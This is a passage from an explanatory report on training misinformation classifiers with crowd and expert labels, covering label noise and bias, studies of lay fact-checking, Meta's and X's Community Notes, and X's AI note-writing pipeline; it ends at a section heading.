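| 20% | 17% | no |
| 60% | 41% | no |
| 75% | 50% | borderline |
| 90% | 59% | yes |
| 100% | 65% | yes |

The classifier's probabilities also never exceed 65%. A platform that automatically removes posts at 90% would stop removing any, although the classifier could still rank posts correctly from least to most suspicious.

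A majority vote does little to restore the boundary. If checkers are right on 60% of false posts and 80% of true ones, labels from single checkers put the boundary at 75%. A majority vote among five such checkers raises accuracy to 68% on false posts and 94% on true ones, but lowers the boundary only to 71%.

### Errors that depend on topic or politics

The calculation assumes that the crowd errs at the same rates on every subject. If those rates, a and b, vary with a post's content, the boundary varies too, and the classifier learns the crowd's prejudice as if it were information about the subject.

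Suppose most checkers support party A. On posts that favour A, they label 60% of false posts true and 5% of true posts false. If η is the probability that a post is false, the classifier learns to predict a "false" label with probability 0.05 + 0.35η. This never exceeds 40%, which is below the 50% threshold for flagging, so the classifier will not flag a post favouring A even if it is certainly false. On posts that favour party B, the same checkers label 5% of false posts true and 40% of true posts false. The learned probability is then 0.40 + 0.55η, so the classifier flags any post favouring B that is more than 18% likely to be false.

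The classifier can learn this difference from any words that distinguish the two kinds of post, such as politicians' names. More labels from the same crowd make the problem worse, because the classifier learns the crowd's pattern more precisely. Retraining also spreads the bias, because the classifier repeats the crowd's error on every similar post, including those that no checker sees. Models trained on people's ratings of Community Notes carry the same risk.

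A classifier trained on the Udine workers' ratings of Australian statements would learn to overrate the truthfulness of one party's politicians, whether or not the workers overrated them out of party loyalty.

### Relabelling doubtful posts

Asking more people about each post can reduce these errors, but it leaves fewer posts to learn from. Suppose each person is right 70% of the time on both classes and errs independently. By the rule above, training on single answers takes 6.25 times as many labels as training on perfect ones. Training on five-person majorities takes only 2.2 times as many, but each label requires five judgments, for a total of 11 judgments per perfect label. By this estimate, an operator with plenty of posts should ask one person about each.

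Totakura and colleagues conclude the opposite, that having several people label the same item is probably better. The rule does not account for two features of their experiment. Their workers' accuracy varied widely, with a standard deviation of 24 points on the film plots, so a single answer might come from someone close to guessing. Their classifier also learned from only a few hundred labels, and a large neural network can memorise wrong labels when it has few correct ones to offset them. An operator can test both schemes on the same budget by comparing the resulting classifiers on posts with known answers.

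Asking more people does not help when everyone makes the same mistake. All ten workers gave the wrong topic for 89 of the 3,000 news articles. One of these articles reported a Bloomberg survey that found traders pessimistic about the dollar. Nine workers chose "business" and one chose "sports", but the stored label was "world". Many readers would also choose "business", so some of the crowd's "errors" may be errors in the stored labels.

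A cheaper approach is to relabel only the suspicious posts. CoALFake finds them with a method called confident learning:

1. Train a simple classifier on four fifths of the labelled articles, apply it to the remaining fifth, and repeat until every article has a probability from a classifier that did not learn from it.
2. For each class, average the probability that the classifier gives to that class over the articles labelled with it. This average becomes the threshold for a confident prediction.
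3. Count the articles whose label is one class but whose probability passes the threshold for the other. These counts give an estimate of how many labels in each class are wrong.
4. Send that number of articles to people, starting with those whose probability for their current label is lowest.

If the classifier gives articles labelled "fake" an average probability of 0.8 of being fake, an article labelled "real" with a probability of 0.85 of being fake counts as suspect. The method works when mistakes are scattered among similar articles with correct labels, but it fails when the crowd mislabels most articles on a subject, because the classifier learns the same mistake and gives the wrong labels high probabilities. The method may then send the few correct labels on that subject back for correction.

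### Correcting for known error rates

An operator who knows a and b can correct the classifier without relabelling anything. In the example with 35% and 5%, the true probability is (learned probability − 0.05)/0.6. A post with a true probability of 50% has a learned probability of 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 35%, so flagging posts above 35% restores the original boundary.

Loss correction makes the same adjustment during training. The loss is the penalty that training reduces, and it normally compares the classifier's probability, p, with the label. The corrected loss instead compares 0.05 + 0.6p with the crowd's label. The classifier then fits the labels best when p is the probability that the post is false, rather than the probability that the crowd calls it false.

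The error rates have to be estimated from posts with known answers. If experts identify 200 false posts and the crowd mislabels 35% of them, the estimated error rate has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. The correction also needs separate rates for any subject on which the crowd errs differently. In the example of the two parties, an operator would need expert judgments on posts favouring each party. The correction becomes unreliable as a + b approaches 1, because the crowd is then almost as likely to label a true post false as it is to label a false post false.

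### Why the test set needs correct labels

A test set with crowd labels can hide the errors that retraining introduces. In the earlier example, if half of the posts favouring party A are false, a perfect classifier would agree with the crowd on 40% of the false posts and 95% of the true ones, so its measured accuracy would be 67.5%. A biased classifier that never flags a post favouring A would agree with the crowd on 60% of the false posts and 95% of the true ones, so its measured accuracy would be 77.5%, ten points higher.

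Experts therefore need to label the test posts independently of the crowd, and the operator has to keep those posts out of training. With a thousand test posts, a measured accuracy of around 84% has a standard error of about 1.2 points. A much smaller test set may miss the two-point differences that selection made in the experiments above.

Yoo and Khudabukhsh argue in *Auditing and Robustifying COVID-19 Misinformation Datasets via Anticontent Sampling* that small collections of a rare kind of content give classifiers too few varied examples of other content. High scores on a test set drawn from the same collection may therefore not carry over to a live platform. A fair test of retraining would use a random sample of new posts from that platform.

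### A newsroom service that learns from journalists

*Journalist-in-the-Loop* (Karmakharm, Aletras and Bontcheva, 2019) describes an open-source web service, built at the University of Sheffield, that covers every step from collecting human feedback to retraining the classifier. When a journalist looks up a tweet, the service shows the replies and a prediction on a scale from false through unverified to true. The journalist can record a verdict, with evidence if possible, and mark which replies support or deny the claim. The feedback therefore comes from professionals, who are asked for no more than ten to fifteen labels per rumour.

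The service stores each verdict and uses it when the classifier is next updated. If several journalists have judged a tweet, the label is the most common verdict, provided it has at least half the votes. A single journalist's verdict becomes the label if nobody else has voted. Karmakharm and colleagues planned to weight users by the accuracy and quality of the evidence they provide.

The first classifier, trained on 272 rumours, classified 17 of 28 test rumours correctly (60.7%), while the best rival methods got 16. Karmakharm and colleagues expected accuracy to improve as journalists added labels, but they report no score after retraining. An earlier study by Lukasik and colleagues (2015) supported this expectation, as ten human labels from a new rumour improved accuracy by at least 10%.

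The design would also make improvement hard to measure. At each update, the service randomly splits all the labelled rumours, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. The test posts therefore change with each version, and more and more of their labels come from the journalists who supply the training data. A higher score might mean that the classifier had improved, that the new test posts were easier, or that it had learned the journalists' shared mistakes.

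### A benchmark that grows with its detector's help

*XFACTA* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2025) also has people check a model's flags, but it uses their answers to extend a dataset. Xiao, Han and colleagues collected 1,200 real and 1,200 fake posts from X, each combining text and images. The real posts came from large news organisations, and BBC journalists or Community Notes had identified the fake ones as false. The detector is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, instructed to search for evidence and reason in several steps. It was 88.8% accurate on the test posts.

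Xiao and colleagues then collected 500 new posts from popular accounts that often write about controversial subjects. The detector marked 265 as fake and 235 as real, and wrote an explanation for each verdict. Human reviewers can use these explanations to check the verdicts and decide which posts to add to the dataset. The additions can keep the dataset current as older posts enter the training data of new language models. The detector's parameters do not change, so a classifier could benefit only if someone later trained it on the enlarged dataset. Xiao and colleagues consider the original 2,400 posts too few for training.

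The paper does not report how many of the 500 verdicts were right, but another of its tests allows an estimate. On 1,200 recent claims from the fact-checking site Snopes, the detector was right on 93.0% of false claims and 85.5% of true ones. At those rates, about 37 of the 265 "fake" verdicts and 17 of the 235 "real" ones would be wrong. Reviewers who read a persuasive explanation before forming their own view may miss some of these mistakes, and any they miss become the benchmark's correct answers. If reviewers accepted every verdict, the detector would score 100% on the new posts even though it misjudged about 54 of them.

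## Facebook's use of lay reviewers and user reports

Facebook combined a model, lay people and professional fact-checkers on a live platform. In December 2019 it announced a US pilot called Community Review, in which paid non-experts would review the model's output before the fact-checkers did. Critics were then accusing the company of identifying misinformation too slowly, according to Axios' *Facebook adding part-time fact-checking contractors* (2019).

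### From the model's signals to a rating

Silverman (2019), in *Helping Fact-Checkers Identify False Claims Faster*, sets out the process. Silverman was a product manager at Facebook.

1. A model picks out possible misinformation from signals such as comments that express disbelief, and whether the page sharing the post has spread misinformation before.
2. Facebook sends these posts to a group of community reviewers, who are contractors.
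3. The reviewers identify each post's main claim and search for other sources that support or contradict it.
4. Fact-checkers see the reviewers' collective assessment, which can help them choose what to check. They then do their own research and give the official rating.

If a post claims that a celebrity has died, for example, reviewers might mark the claim as uncorroborated because they find no other report of the death, or find that the celebrity is due to perform that evening. A lack of other reports is good evidence against a celebrity's death, which many outlets would report within minutes. It is weaker evidence against a local story or a newspaper's exclusive, which may be true but have only one source on its first day.

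According to Rappler, the contractor Appen recruited and vetted the reviewers. Facebook had the polling company YouGov compare them with American Facebook users. YouGov found that the reviewers reflected the range of users' political views and that their judgments matched what most users would conclude. This shows that the group was representative, but not that its judgments were accurate, because reviewers who believed a hoax would still match most users if those users would believe it too.

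Fact-checkers' time was scarce, and Facebook had already tried other ways to direct it. In an interview with Poynter (2018), the company described an American pilot that alerted fact-checkers to posts predicted to be false and likely to go viral. Detective ranks stories by the same two criteria.

### Which answers trained the model

Silverman describes the signals the model used but not the labels it was trained on. Readers' comments were inputs, as were users' reports of false news, which Allen and colleagues (2021) list among the signals. A page's history of misinformation presumably came from earlier fact-checks, so fact-checkers' verdicts were probably inputs too. The community reviewers' assessments went to the fact-checkers.

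Any of these answers could also have served as training labels, but Silverman does not mention retraining. Facebook announced the pilot before it had results and promised to evaluate it through its own research, academics and fact-checking partners. The announcement therefore does not show whether the reviewers' work improved the model, or by how much.

A fact-checker's rating could also affect many posts without retraining. In claim matching, software looks for other posts that repeat an already rated claim, and the platform applies the same label to them. Full Fact, a British organisation that joined Facebook's fact-checking programme in January 2019, asked the company to be more open about its use of AI in claim matching.

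### Why raw user reports failed

Users could report a story as false without giving evidence, and many of their reports had little to do with accuracy. Tessa Lyons, the Facebook product manager in charge of fighting misinformation, told the *Washington Post* in 2018 that people reported stories "simply because they disagree with the premise" (quoted in The Week, *Facebook is rating your trustworthiness*). Others were trying to harm a particular publisher.

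The number of such reports partly depends on how many opponents a story reaches. Suppose a true story about a politician reaches 100,000 people, 40,000 of whom oppose the politician, and one opponent in 200 reports it as false, for a total of 200 reports. If a hoax reaches 10,000 people and one in 100 reports it, it gets only 100 reports, so a system that ranks stories by number of reports puts the true story first. Dividing by audience size corrects the order, because the rates are 0.2% for the true story and 1% for the hoax. But if the hoax circulates mainly among people who want to believe it, perhaps only one in 1,000 will report it, and the true story will again look more suspicious.

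Collecting more reports does not help, and a classifier trained on them would learn to treat controversial stories as false ones.

Facebook responded by estimating how reliable each user's reports were. Drawing on the same interview, Morris (2018) writes in *Facebook Is Rating How Trustworthy You Are* that the company scored users between zero and one, and that Lyons called the score one tool among several. According to The Next Web's *Facebook implements trust scoring for all users* (2018), Lyons would name only one criterion, a person's history of reports. The company kept the others secret to make the system harder to game.

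Facebook disputed part of the coverage, saying that users had no single, unified reputation score, according to Scroll.in's *Facebook is rating users’ trustworthiness on a scale from zero to one*. PR Daily's *Facebook continues to fight fake news with user ‘trust scores’* reports that the company acknowledged having a system against illegitimate reporting. Both statements can be true if the score covered only how people reported news.

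Such a score, like Detective's estimates, can be misleading when people report selectively, for example when partisans report only the other side's false stories. Without the formula, outsiders cannot tell whether Facebook accounted for this.

### A test on articles from Facebook

Facebook avoided some of these problems in Community Review by choosing who judged each post. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested how well lay people do under that arrangement, using articles that Facebook supplied. The researchers worked with Facebook's Community Review team (Nieman Lab, 2020), so the test was not entirely independent. The Hewlett Foundation provided funding.

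Facebook's automated selection favoured articles about civic or health topics, articles that its models predicted were false or misleading, and articles that many people had shared. Any one of these reasons was enough, so the models may not have flagged every article. Allen and colleagues started with 796 articles, removed 299 with no factual claim in the headline or opening sentence and 34 with dead links, then drew 207 at random from the rest. Facebook's software classed 109 of the 207 as political.

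In February 2020, 1,128 Americans on Mechanical Turk each rated 20 articles, which gave about 100 ratings per article. Half saw only the headline and opening sentence, and the other half also saw the publisher's web address. They rated each article on seven scales, including how accurate, reliable and unbiased it was, and the researchers averaged the seven answers. Three professional fact-checkers answered the same questions after reading the full articles and researching the claims online.

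The professionals often disagreed. All three chose the same category ("true", "misleading", "false" or "not sure") for only 49.3% of articles, and for 8.7% each chose a different one. Their average ratings correlated at 0.62 overall, 0.56 for political articles and 0.69 for the others.

The researchers built politically balanced panels of 2 to 26 raters by drawing, for each article, equal numbers of ratings from people who preferred the Democrats and people who preferred the Republicans. They repeated the draw 1,000 times for each panel size. When raters knew the publisher, the ratings of an eight-person panel correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average rating, which was not significantly below the 0.62 correlation among the fact-checkers. When raters did not know the publisher, the correlation was not significantly below 0.62 once the panel had twelve people (0.57). With 22 people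 who knew the publisher, the correlation was 0.66, significantly higher than 0.62.

These figures make the crowd look better than it was. Allen and colleagues compared the panels with the average of three fact-checkers, but compared each fact-checker with one colleague at a time. An average is an easier target because some of the individual quirks cancel out. If the three sets of ratings are equally spread out and correlate at 0.62, a correlation with their average can be converted into a typical correlation with one fact-checker by multiplying it by

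√((1 + 2 × 0.62)/3) = 0.864.

The 22-person panel's 0.66 then falls to 0.57, and the eight-person panel's 0.58 falls to 0.50, both below one fact-checker's 0.62. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers’ Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021) uses figures in the appendix to the Allen study and also finds that, on equal terms, about fifty people reading headlines did slightly worse than one fact-checker.

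The crowd's ratings were still informative. A group of 26 people who knew the publisher rated an article that most fact-checkers called true higher than one that most did not 86% of the time. When the researchers used the ratings to sort articles into "true" and "not true", accuracy was 82.6% on articles where the fact-checkers were unanimous, which were about half of the 207, and 74.2% on the rest.

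Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, but a panel of 26 Democrats was not reliably better than a balanced one. A balanced panel of people with above-average political knowledge was not reliably better either, though selecting such people roughly halved the number of raters needed to reach the fact-checkers' level of agreement. At the rate the researchers paid, ten ratings cost about 90 cents per article.

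Allen and colleagues could not audit how Facebook chose the articles, and they note that it may have deliberately supplied easy ones. Their method did substantially better on headlines that researchers had picked for an earlier study, which counts against that possibility. They also suggest using crowd ratings as training data so that models adapt faster to new topics, but did not train a model to test this.

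### What research adds

The lay people in that study did no research, unlike Facebook's community reviewers. To measure the effect of research, Resnick and colleagues used 368 articles from the Allen study and from *Moderating with the Mob*, the New York study of recent news. Facebook funded this work, and Resnick was a paid consultant to the company until May 2020.

The researchers randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to one of three tasks. The first group read each article and rated how misleading it was. The second also had to search for evidence and submit the best link they found. The third instead reviewed up to four links from the second group, including those most popular with liberals, moderates and conservatives. For each task, 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives rated every article.

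Four journalists rated the articles too, after doing their own research. To compare crowds and journalists on equal terms, the researchers measured how well each panel's average matched the ratings of a single journalist outside the panel.

| | Article only | Own search | Other people's links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between liberals' and conservatives' averages | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Raters needed to match one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
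| Raters needed to match two journalists | more than 54 | 7.1 | 13.6 |
| Raters needed to match three journalists | more than 54 | 15.2 | more than 54 |

Having reviewers research the articles made a large difference, especially for bigger panels. Liberals and conservatives agreed most when they reviewed shared links, but their average judgment was better when they searched separately. Resnick and colleagues suggest that this is because people who read the same links made the same mistakes. Research also need not raise the total cost. Workers received 50 cents per article without research and a dollar with it, so four workers who did research would cost $4 per article, the same as eight who did not.

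Some of the benefit may come from selecting more diligent workers, since only 28% of those assigned to do their own search passed the qualification stage, compared with 41% of those who only read the article. Performance also seemed weaker on the political articles from Facebook, where 54 people doing their own research could not match three journalists.

### Why crowds did worse on fresh news

*Moderating with the Mob* came to a less favourable conclusion than either study. Sanderson and Tucker (2021), who helped design it, describe its method in *A Modest Ox*. Each day the researchers took the most popular new article from each of three groups of low-quality sources: left-leaning, right-leaning and without a clear slant. About 90 Americans judged each article, and the researchers treated as correct the answer that professional fact-checkers gave most often.

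Panels of ordinary people matched the fact-checkers' most common answer less than 63% of the time, while a single fact-checker matched the most common answer of the others 72.8% of the time. Limiting the panels to people with high political knowledge raised the figure only to 64%. The researchers also gave the crowd's answers to machine-learning models. Most did no better than a simple vote, but two reached 68%, close to the 69.4% that a fact-checker achieved on the same articles. Because these two were the best of several methods, their results may be partly luck.

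With only 135 articles in the study, Resnick and colleagues calculate a margin of error of about eight percentage points for an accuracy of 65%. They note that the gap between a 25-person panel (62%) and a fact-checker (69%) could easily be due to chance.

Sanderson and Tucker point to three differences from the study by Allen and colleagues:

- **Sources.** Their articles all came from low-quality sites, while Facebook's came from a mixture. In unpublished work, they found that people judge mainstream news more accurately.
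- **Time.** Their participants judged articles within three days of publication, often before any fact-check appeared. Many of Facebook's articles were months or years old.
- **Text.** Their participants received the full article instead of the headline and opening sentence.

The Resnick study helps separate these explanations because it reused 98 of the articles from low-quality sites. On these articles, nineteen or more lay people matched another journalist's ratings better than a panel of three journalists did, although the journalists agreed with one another less. Low-quality sources alone therefore do not make the task impossible for a crowd. Reading the full text is also unlikely to have caused the poor results, since eight people who read whole articles could match one journalist.

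That leaves time as a strong candidate, because Resnick's workers judged the articles weeks or months after publication, when a search could turn up corrections. But their task also differed. They had to pass a test of the instructions and a short political quiz, and the best results came from those required to do research. To isolate the effect of time, researchers would have to give the same task to similar people on the day of publication and again months later.

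The results on fresh news matter most for a platform deciding whether to label a post, because a verdict that takes a month to become reliable comes too late. Retraining can wait longer, so an operator could collect crowd labels once the evidence is available and use them to train a classifier for later posts, though the classifier would lag behind new topics. Resnick and colleagues favour slower uses like these, including training data and appeals against moderation decisions.

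### Meta's change of policy

Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced in January 2025 that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States and introduce its own Community Notes. It tested the system in March and launched it in April, according to Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes*. Users write notes to add context to posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. As on X, other people see a note only if contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

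According to Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), contributors must be over 18, have an account in good standing that is at least six months old, and have either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication. Meta admits them gradually and at random from a waiting list. Later in 2025 it began testing a version in which anyone could rate notes or request one.

Under Community Review, a model chose the posts and professionals gave the verdict, whereas contributors now do both. Meta's *Community Notes* states that the community decides what gets written and rated. The change ends a supply of professional verdicts on American posts that could have served as training labels. Meta still removes some misinformation itself, which Meta's *Community Notes PAO* specifies as false content likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interference with political processes.

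According to Meta, more than 1.4 million contributors had produced over 50,000 notes by September 2026, and more than 200 million Americans saw a note in July. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) argues that these figures are weak evidence of effectiveness. In 2025, Meta applied fact-checking labels to 49.3 million pieces of content in the European Union. Labels probably outnumber notes mainly because claim matching extends one rating to every copy of a post, while each copy needs its own note. Notes also do not reduce a post's reach, whereas a "false" rating did under the old American programme.

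Meta, by contrast, told the news site Indicator that notes now appear on twice as many American posts a day as fact-checks used to. Meta publishes about 240 notes a day, which would mean about 120 posts a day were fact-checked. The European figure is equivalent to about 135,000 labels a day, so Meta's American comparison probably leaves out the copies that software labelled.

Notes also cover different claims. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram had a note, compared with 20.5% on X. The posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud in New York. Meta replied that its programme is newer and needs time.

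For *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 published notes from a single month before the American midterm elections in November 2026. A language model labelled 1,669 of them, about a quarter, as political, and Mantzarlis agreed with 90% of its labels in a sample. Some of the notes corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had formerly barred fact-checkers from rating. Many others gave opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact. The collection contains no rejected notes, because Meta publishes only notes from the previous 24 hours that raters found helpful. Outside researchers therefore cannot study how people voted, as they can on X.

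Professional fact-checking continues outside the United States, but Meta hopes to replace it there too. In September 2026 the company began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. The Buenos Aires Times (2026) reports that during the test, the public will not see any notes and fact-checking will continue unchanged. Meta has given no date for a full launch.

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, had warned in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026) that notes could create risks under repressive governments, around some elections and during conflicts, though they could also improve online discussion. After the Latin American test began, the Board urged Meta to keep fact-checkers alongside notes, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).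 Mündges points out that Meta's announcement of the test did not name any result that would lead it to keep fact-checkers.

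## AI-written Community Notes on X and the ratings that train them

Meta's notes follow the model of X, where AI programs have written notes alongside people since September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works and gives detailed figures for June 2026. It focuses mainly on the Community Writer, an AI system that writes about half of the notes X shows to the public. Several of the system's models are trained on past ratings, and new ratings determine which of its notes appear. Miller and colleagues all work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company that develops the Grok language models, so they are evaluating their own system.

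### Rating a note instead of a claim

Paid workers in the earlier experiments mostly judged whether a statement or article was true. On X, the person or program that writes a note makes that judgment. An AI writer must classify the post as misleading or not misleading when it submits a note, which can have up to 280 characters and must link to a source. Other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. They can add tags to explain their rating, such as "Incorrect information", but they don't vote on the classification.

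A high rating usually implies that the post needed correcting. A low one is harder to interpret, because the rater may think the post is true, the note is wrong, or the note is accurate but rude or badly sourced. Many notes also get too few ratings to produce a result. In June 2026, 54% of the notes left with the status "Needs More Ratings" had fewer than the ten ratings that are in effect required for Helpful status.

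The absence of a Helpful note is weak evidence that a post is true. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, describes a rumour that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The rumour began with screenshots of the Associated Press website as the agency updated its totals. The agency and California's governor disputed it, and both people and AI writers proposed notes, but none got through the rating process. In training data for a model that predicts which posts will receive a Helpful note, these posts would be labelled negative, the same as posts that needed no correction.

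### The bridging algorithm

X does not average the ratings. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the scoring method, which they developed at Twitter when Community Notes still had that name. The program predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

where a helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The terms are:

- μ, the general tendency of raters to find notes helpful
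- i_u, the leniency of this rater
- i_n, the helpfulness of this note once the other terms are accounted for
- f_u and f_n, the viewpoints of the rater and the note, each a single positive or negative number

The program infers viewpoints based on which people tend to agree about which notes, without data on raters' politics. It represents the viewpoint of each rater and each note as a number and multiplies the two, which raises the predicted rating if their signs match and lowers it if they differ.

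The program chooses the values that minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values:

Σ (actual rating − r)² + 0.15(μ² + i_u² + i_n²) + 0.03(f_u² + f_n²)

The penalty on the first three terms is five times the penalty on viewpoints, so the program attributes ratings to viewpoint as far as it can before it gives a note a high i_n. In the 2022 version, a note with an i_n of at least 0.40 got Helpful status, and one at −0.08 or below got "Currently Rated Not Helpful". Notes in between needed more ratings.

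Suppose ten people rate each of two notes, and eight of the ten find each note helpful. The program has already placed every rater at a viewpoint of +1 or −1, and μ + i_u is 0.2 for all of them. Leaving out the penalty, the best fit is:

| | Helpful ratings from the +1 side | Helpful ratings from the −1 side | Average rating | f_n | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
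| Note B | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

For note B, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for the eight people who liked it and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for the two who did not. Note B's viewpoint explains much of its support, so it falls short of the 0.40 threshold, which note A passes. If the penalty applies to every rating, it lowers the scores to about 0.52 for note A and 0.25 for note B, but the outcome is the same.

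In this simplified case, i_n is the average rating the note would have received from equal numbers of raters on each side, minus the baseline of 0.2. A third note would also score 0.6 if all five people on one side and three of five on the other found it helpful. The two sides do not have to rate a note equally highly, but one side cannot get it approved just by supplying most of the raters.

After a first run, the 2022 program dropped raters who had matched the provisional result on fewer than 66% of the notes that counted, along with people who had written too many poor notes. These filters removed roughly half of the raters and ratings. Like Dawid–Skene, they favour people who agree with the result. But here the result already takes viewpoint into account, although a false belief shared by people on both sides can still pass.

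Wojcik and colleagues tested the method in surveys of Twitter users. People who saw a note selected by the method were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes selected by an 84% majority rule. The researchers used that survey to help choose the method, so the 41% may overstate its effect. In a later survey, the reduction was 26%. In the first survey, Republicans rated the selected notes about ten percentage points more helpful than notes from the simpler methods, and Democrats rated them about three points more helpful.

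A note now needs about ten ratings to become Helpful, up from five in 2022. According to the *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), X announced a trial of a new way of aggregating scores in November 2025, after criticism that notes appeared too slowly. The earlier formula was still the core of the algorithm when Li, De and colleagues (2025) wrote *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*.

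### Who may run an AI writer

In July 2025, X began a trial of its AI Note Writer API, which lets outside developers' programs propose notes. Engadget's *X will let AI write Community Notes* reports the company's hope that ratings would help develop more accurate and less biased AI, in what X called "a powerful feedback loop". X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September.

A new writer starts in a test mode in which nobody sees its notes. It has to pass three automated checks on its 50 most recent notes:

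- At least 95% must have working links.
- A classifier must find at least 98% free of harassment and abuse.
- Enough must do well with ClaimOpinion, a small language model that predicts whether people will find a note helpful because it addresses the post's claims without giving an opinion.

The third check compares the new writer's notes with the scores of past Helpful notes. At least 30% of the writer's notes must score above the 20th percentile of Helpful notes, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th. This is a lenient test, since 80% of Helpful notes score above the 20th percentile. Of 65 accounts that began the process, only five failed this check. Another 13 never submitted the 50 notes, and 15 passed but never published. The other 32 published notes, and 19 of them were still active.

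X trained ClaimOpinion on contributors' tags and the status of past notes, so the crowd's earlier judgments influence whether a new writer is admitted, before anyone rates that writer's work.

Once admitted, a writer has a daily limit that depends mainly on its hit rate:

(Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) / all notes

The program does the calculation in two ways and uses the higher result. One covers the last 100 notes. The other covers the last 14 days and leaves out notes with fewer than ten ratings and no final status, which avoids penalising a writer for notes that few people saw.

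| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

Among comparable notes written by people, 10.4% are rated Helpful and 9.0% Not Helpful. The hit rate, which is the difference between the two, is 1.4%. An AI writer with that record would be limited to about five notes a day. The limit falls to two a day if at least eight of the writer's last ten notes with a final status were rated Not Helpful.

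Writers find posts in four feeds, which X builds from users' requests for notes and other signs of doubt, such as a reply asking Grok whether a post is true. The smallest feed lists about 430 posts a day with strong demand for a note, and the largest lists about 24,000 with weaker demand. Posts reach the largest feed sooner, at a median age of about three hours instead of ten. To use the largest feed, a writer needs a hit rate of at least 5% and, over 90 days, at least 100 more Helpful notes than Not Helpful ones.

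The rules are the same for everyone, but outside developers still face obstacles. DiResta built an AI note writer for the 2026 American midterm elections and found that many state and local government websites block automated visitors, so the program often had to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeated what an official had already published. DiResta would have had to pay for the program to read officials' posts on X, whereas the Community Writer's models can search all public posts there.

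### Where crowd answers enter the Community Writer

The Community Writer gets its posts through the same API as outside writers. For each post, it decides whether to attempt a note, drafts several versions, filters them and submits what is left. It then monitors the ratings and deletes notes with poor ratings. Crowd data affects each of these stages.

**Choosing posts.** The Notable Post Model estimates the chance that a post will receive a Helpful note from any writer. It is a small neural network whose inputs include the post's text, its likes and reposts, and how earlier notes on the same author's posts fared. The Community Writer records these inputs when a post appears in a feed, so the model trains only on information available at that point.

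The model let through 17% of posts in the largest feed. Before this filtering, the feed contained 73.4% of all posts on X that received a Helpful note from a person. Afterwards it contained 55.8%, so the model kept about three quarters of the feed's posts with such notes.

Like a strict flagging threshold, the model can reinforce its own mistakes, because a post it rejects counts as having no Helpful note if nobody else writes about it. Human writers can partly correct this because they can write about any post, and a human note rated Helpful on a rejected post corrects that post's label.

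**Drafting.** Two language models research each chosen post and may decline to write a note. One is the general-purpose Grok 4.20, which gets detailed instructions on what makes a good note. The other, CN Grok, was further trained on Community Notes data to improve its research, judgment and presentation. Miller and colleagues say that this training used data on what people had found helpful, and that CN Grok therefore needs only brief instructions. CN Grok's prompt also lists the sources that users suggested most often when requesting notes.

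Each model writes up to three drafts, and ClaimOpinion selects the best from each.

The Helpfulness Rejector, another specially trained Grok model, filters notes by predicting whether a note on a given post will become Helpful. The system runs it five times per note and sets a lower bar for posts with stronger demand for a note.

The Recent Context Rejector uses past ratings as examples in its prompt rather than as training data. The prompt contains the Community Writer's 100 most recent Helpful notes and its 100 most recent notes that contributors rated Not Helpful or that the system deleted because of poor ratings. The rejector is instructed to reject a new note only if it repeats a specific pattern from the failed notes. Another filter, which uses no crowd data, compares screenshots of the post and its sources, for example to check that a source contains the same photograph.

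The Deletion Model checks a published note's ratings every minute. It uses logistic regression on how many of each rating and tag the note has received, counted separately for raters with positive, neutral and negative viewpoints. It can delete a note after three or four ratings if its confidence in the prediction is very high, and it applies a standard threshold from the fifth rating on.

Even three ratings can be strong evidence. If each rater independently has a 70% chance of rating a good note helpful and a 30% chance of rating a bad one helpful, three unhelpful ratings are about 13 times as likely for the bad note. They would still occur for 2.7% of good notes. The evidence is weaker if all three raters share a viewpoint, which is presumably why the model counts the groups separately. If the model deletes a good note, that note never gets the later ratings that might have revealed the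 mistake, and it may then appear among the failures in the Recent Context Rejector's prompt.

Some of this crowd data trains the models, and some is only an input when they run:

| Part of the system | Crowd data in its training | Crowd data it receives when it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Post feeds | none described | requests for notes, other signs of doubt |
| Notable Post Model | which posts received a Helpful note | likes, reposts, the author's record of notes |
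| CN Grok | what people found helpful in the past | sources that users suggested |
| ClaimOpinion | past tags and note statuses | none |
| Helpfulness Rejector | Community Notes data | none described |
| Recent Context Rejector | none described | 200 recent notes and their results |
| Deletion Model | ratings of past notes as they accumulated | ratings of the current note |

An operator can change the 200 examples in a prompt within minutes, while updating what CN Grok has learned takes more training.

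### Results in June 2026

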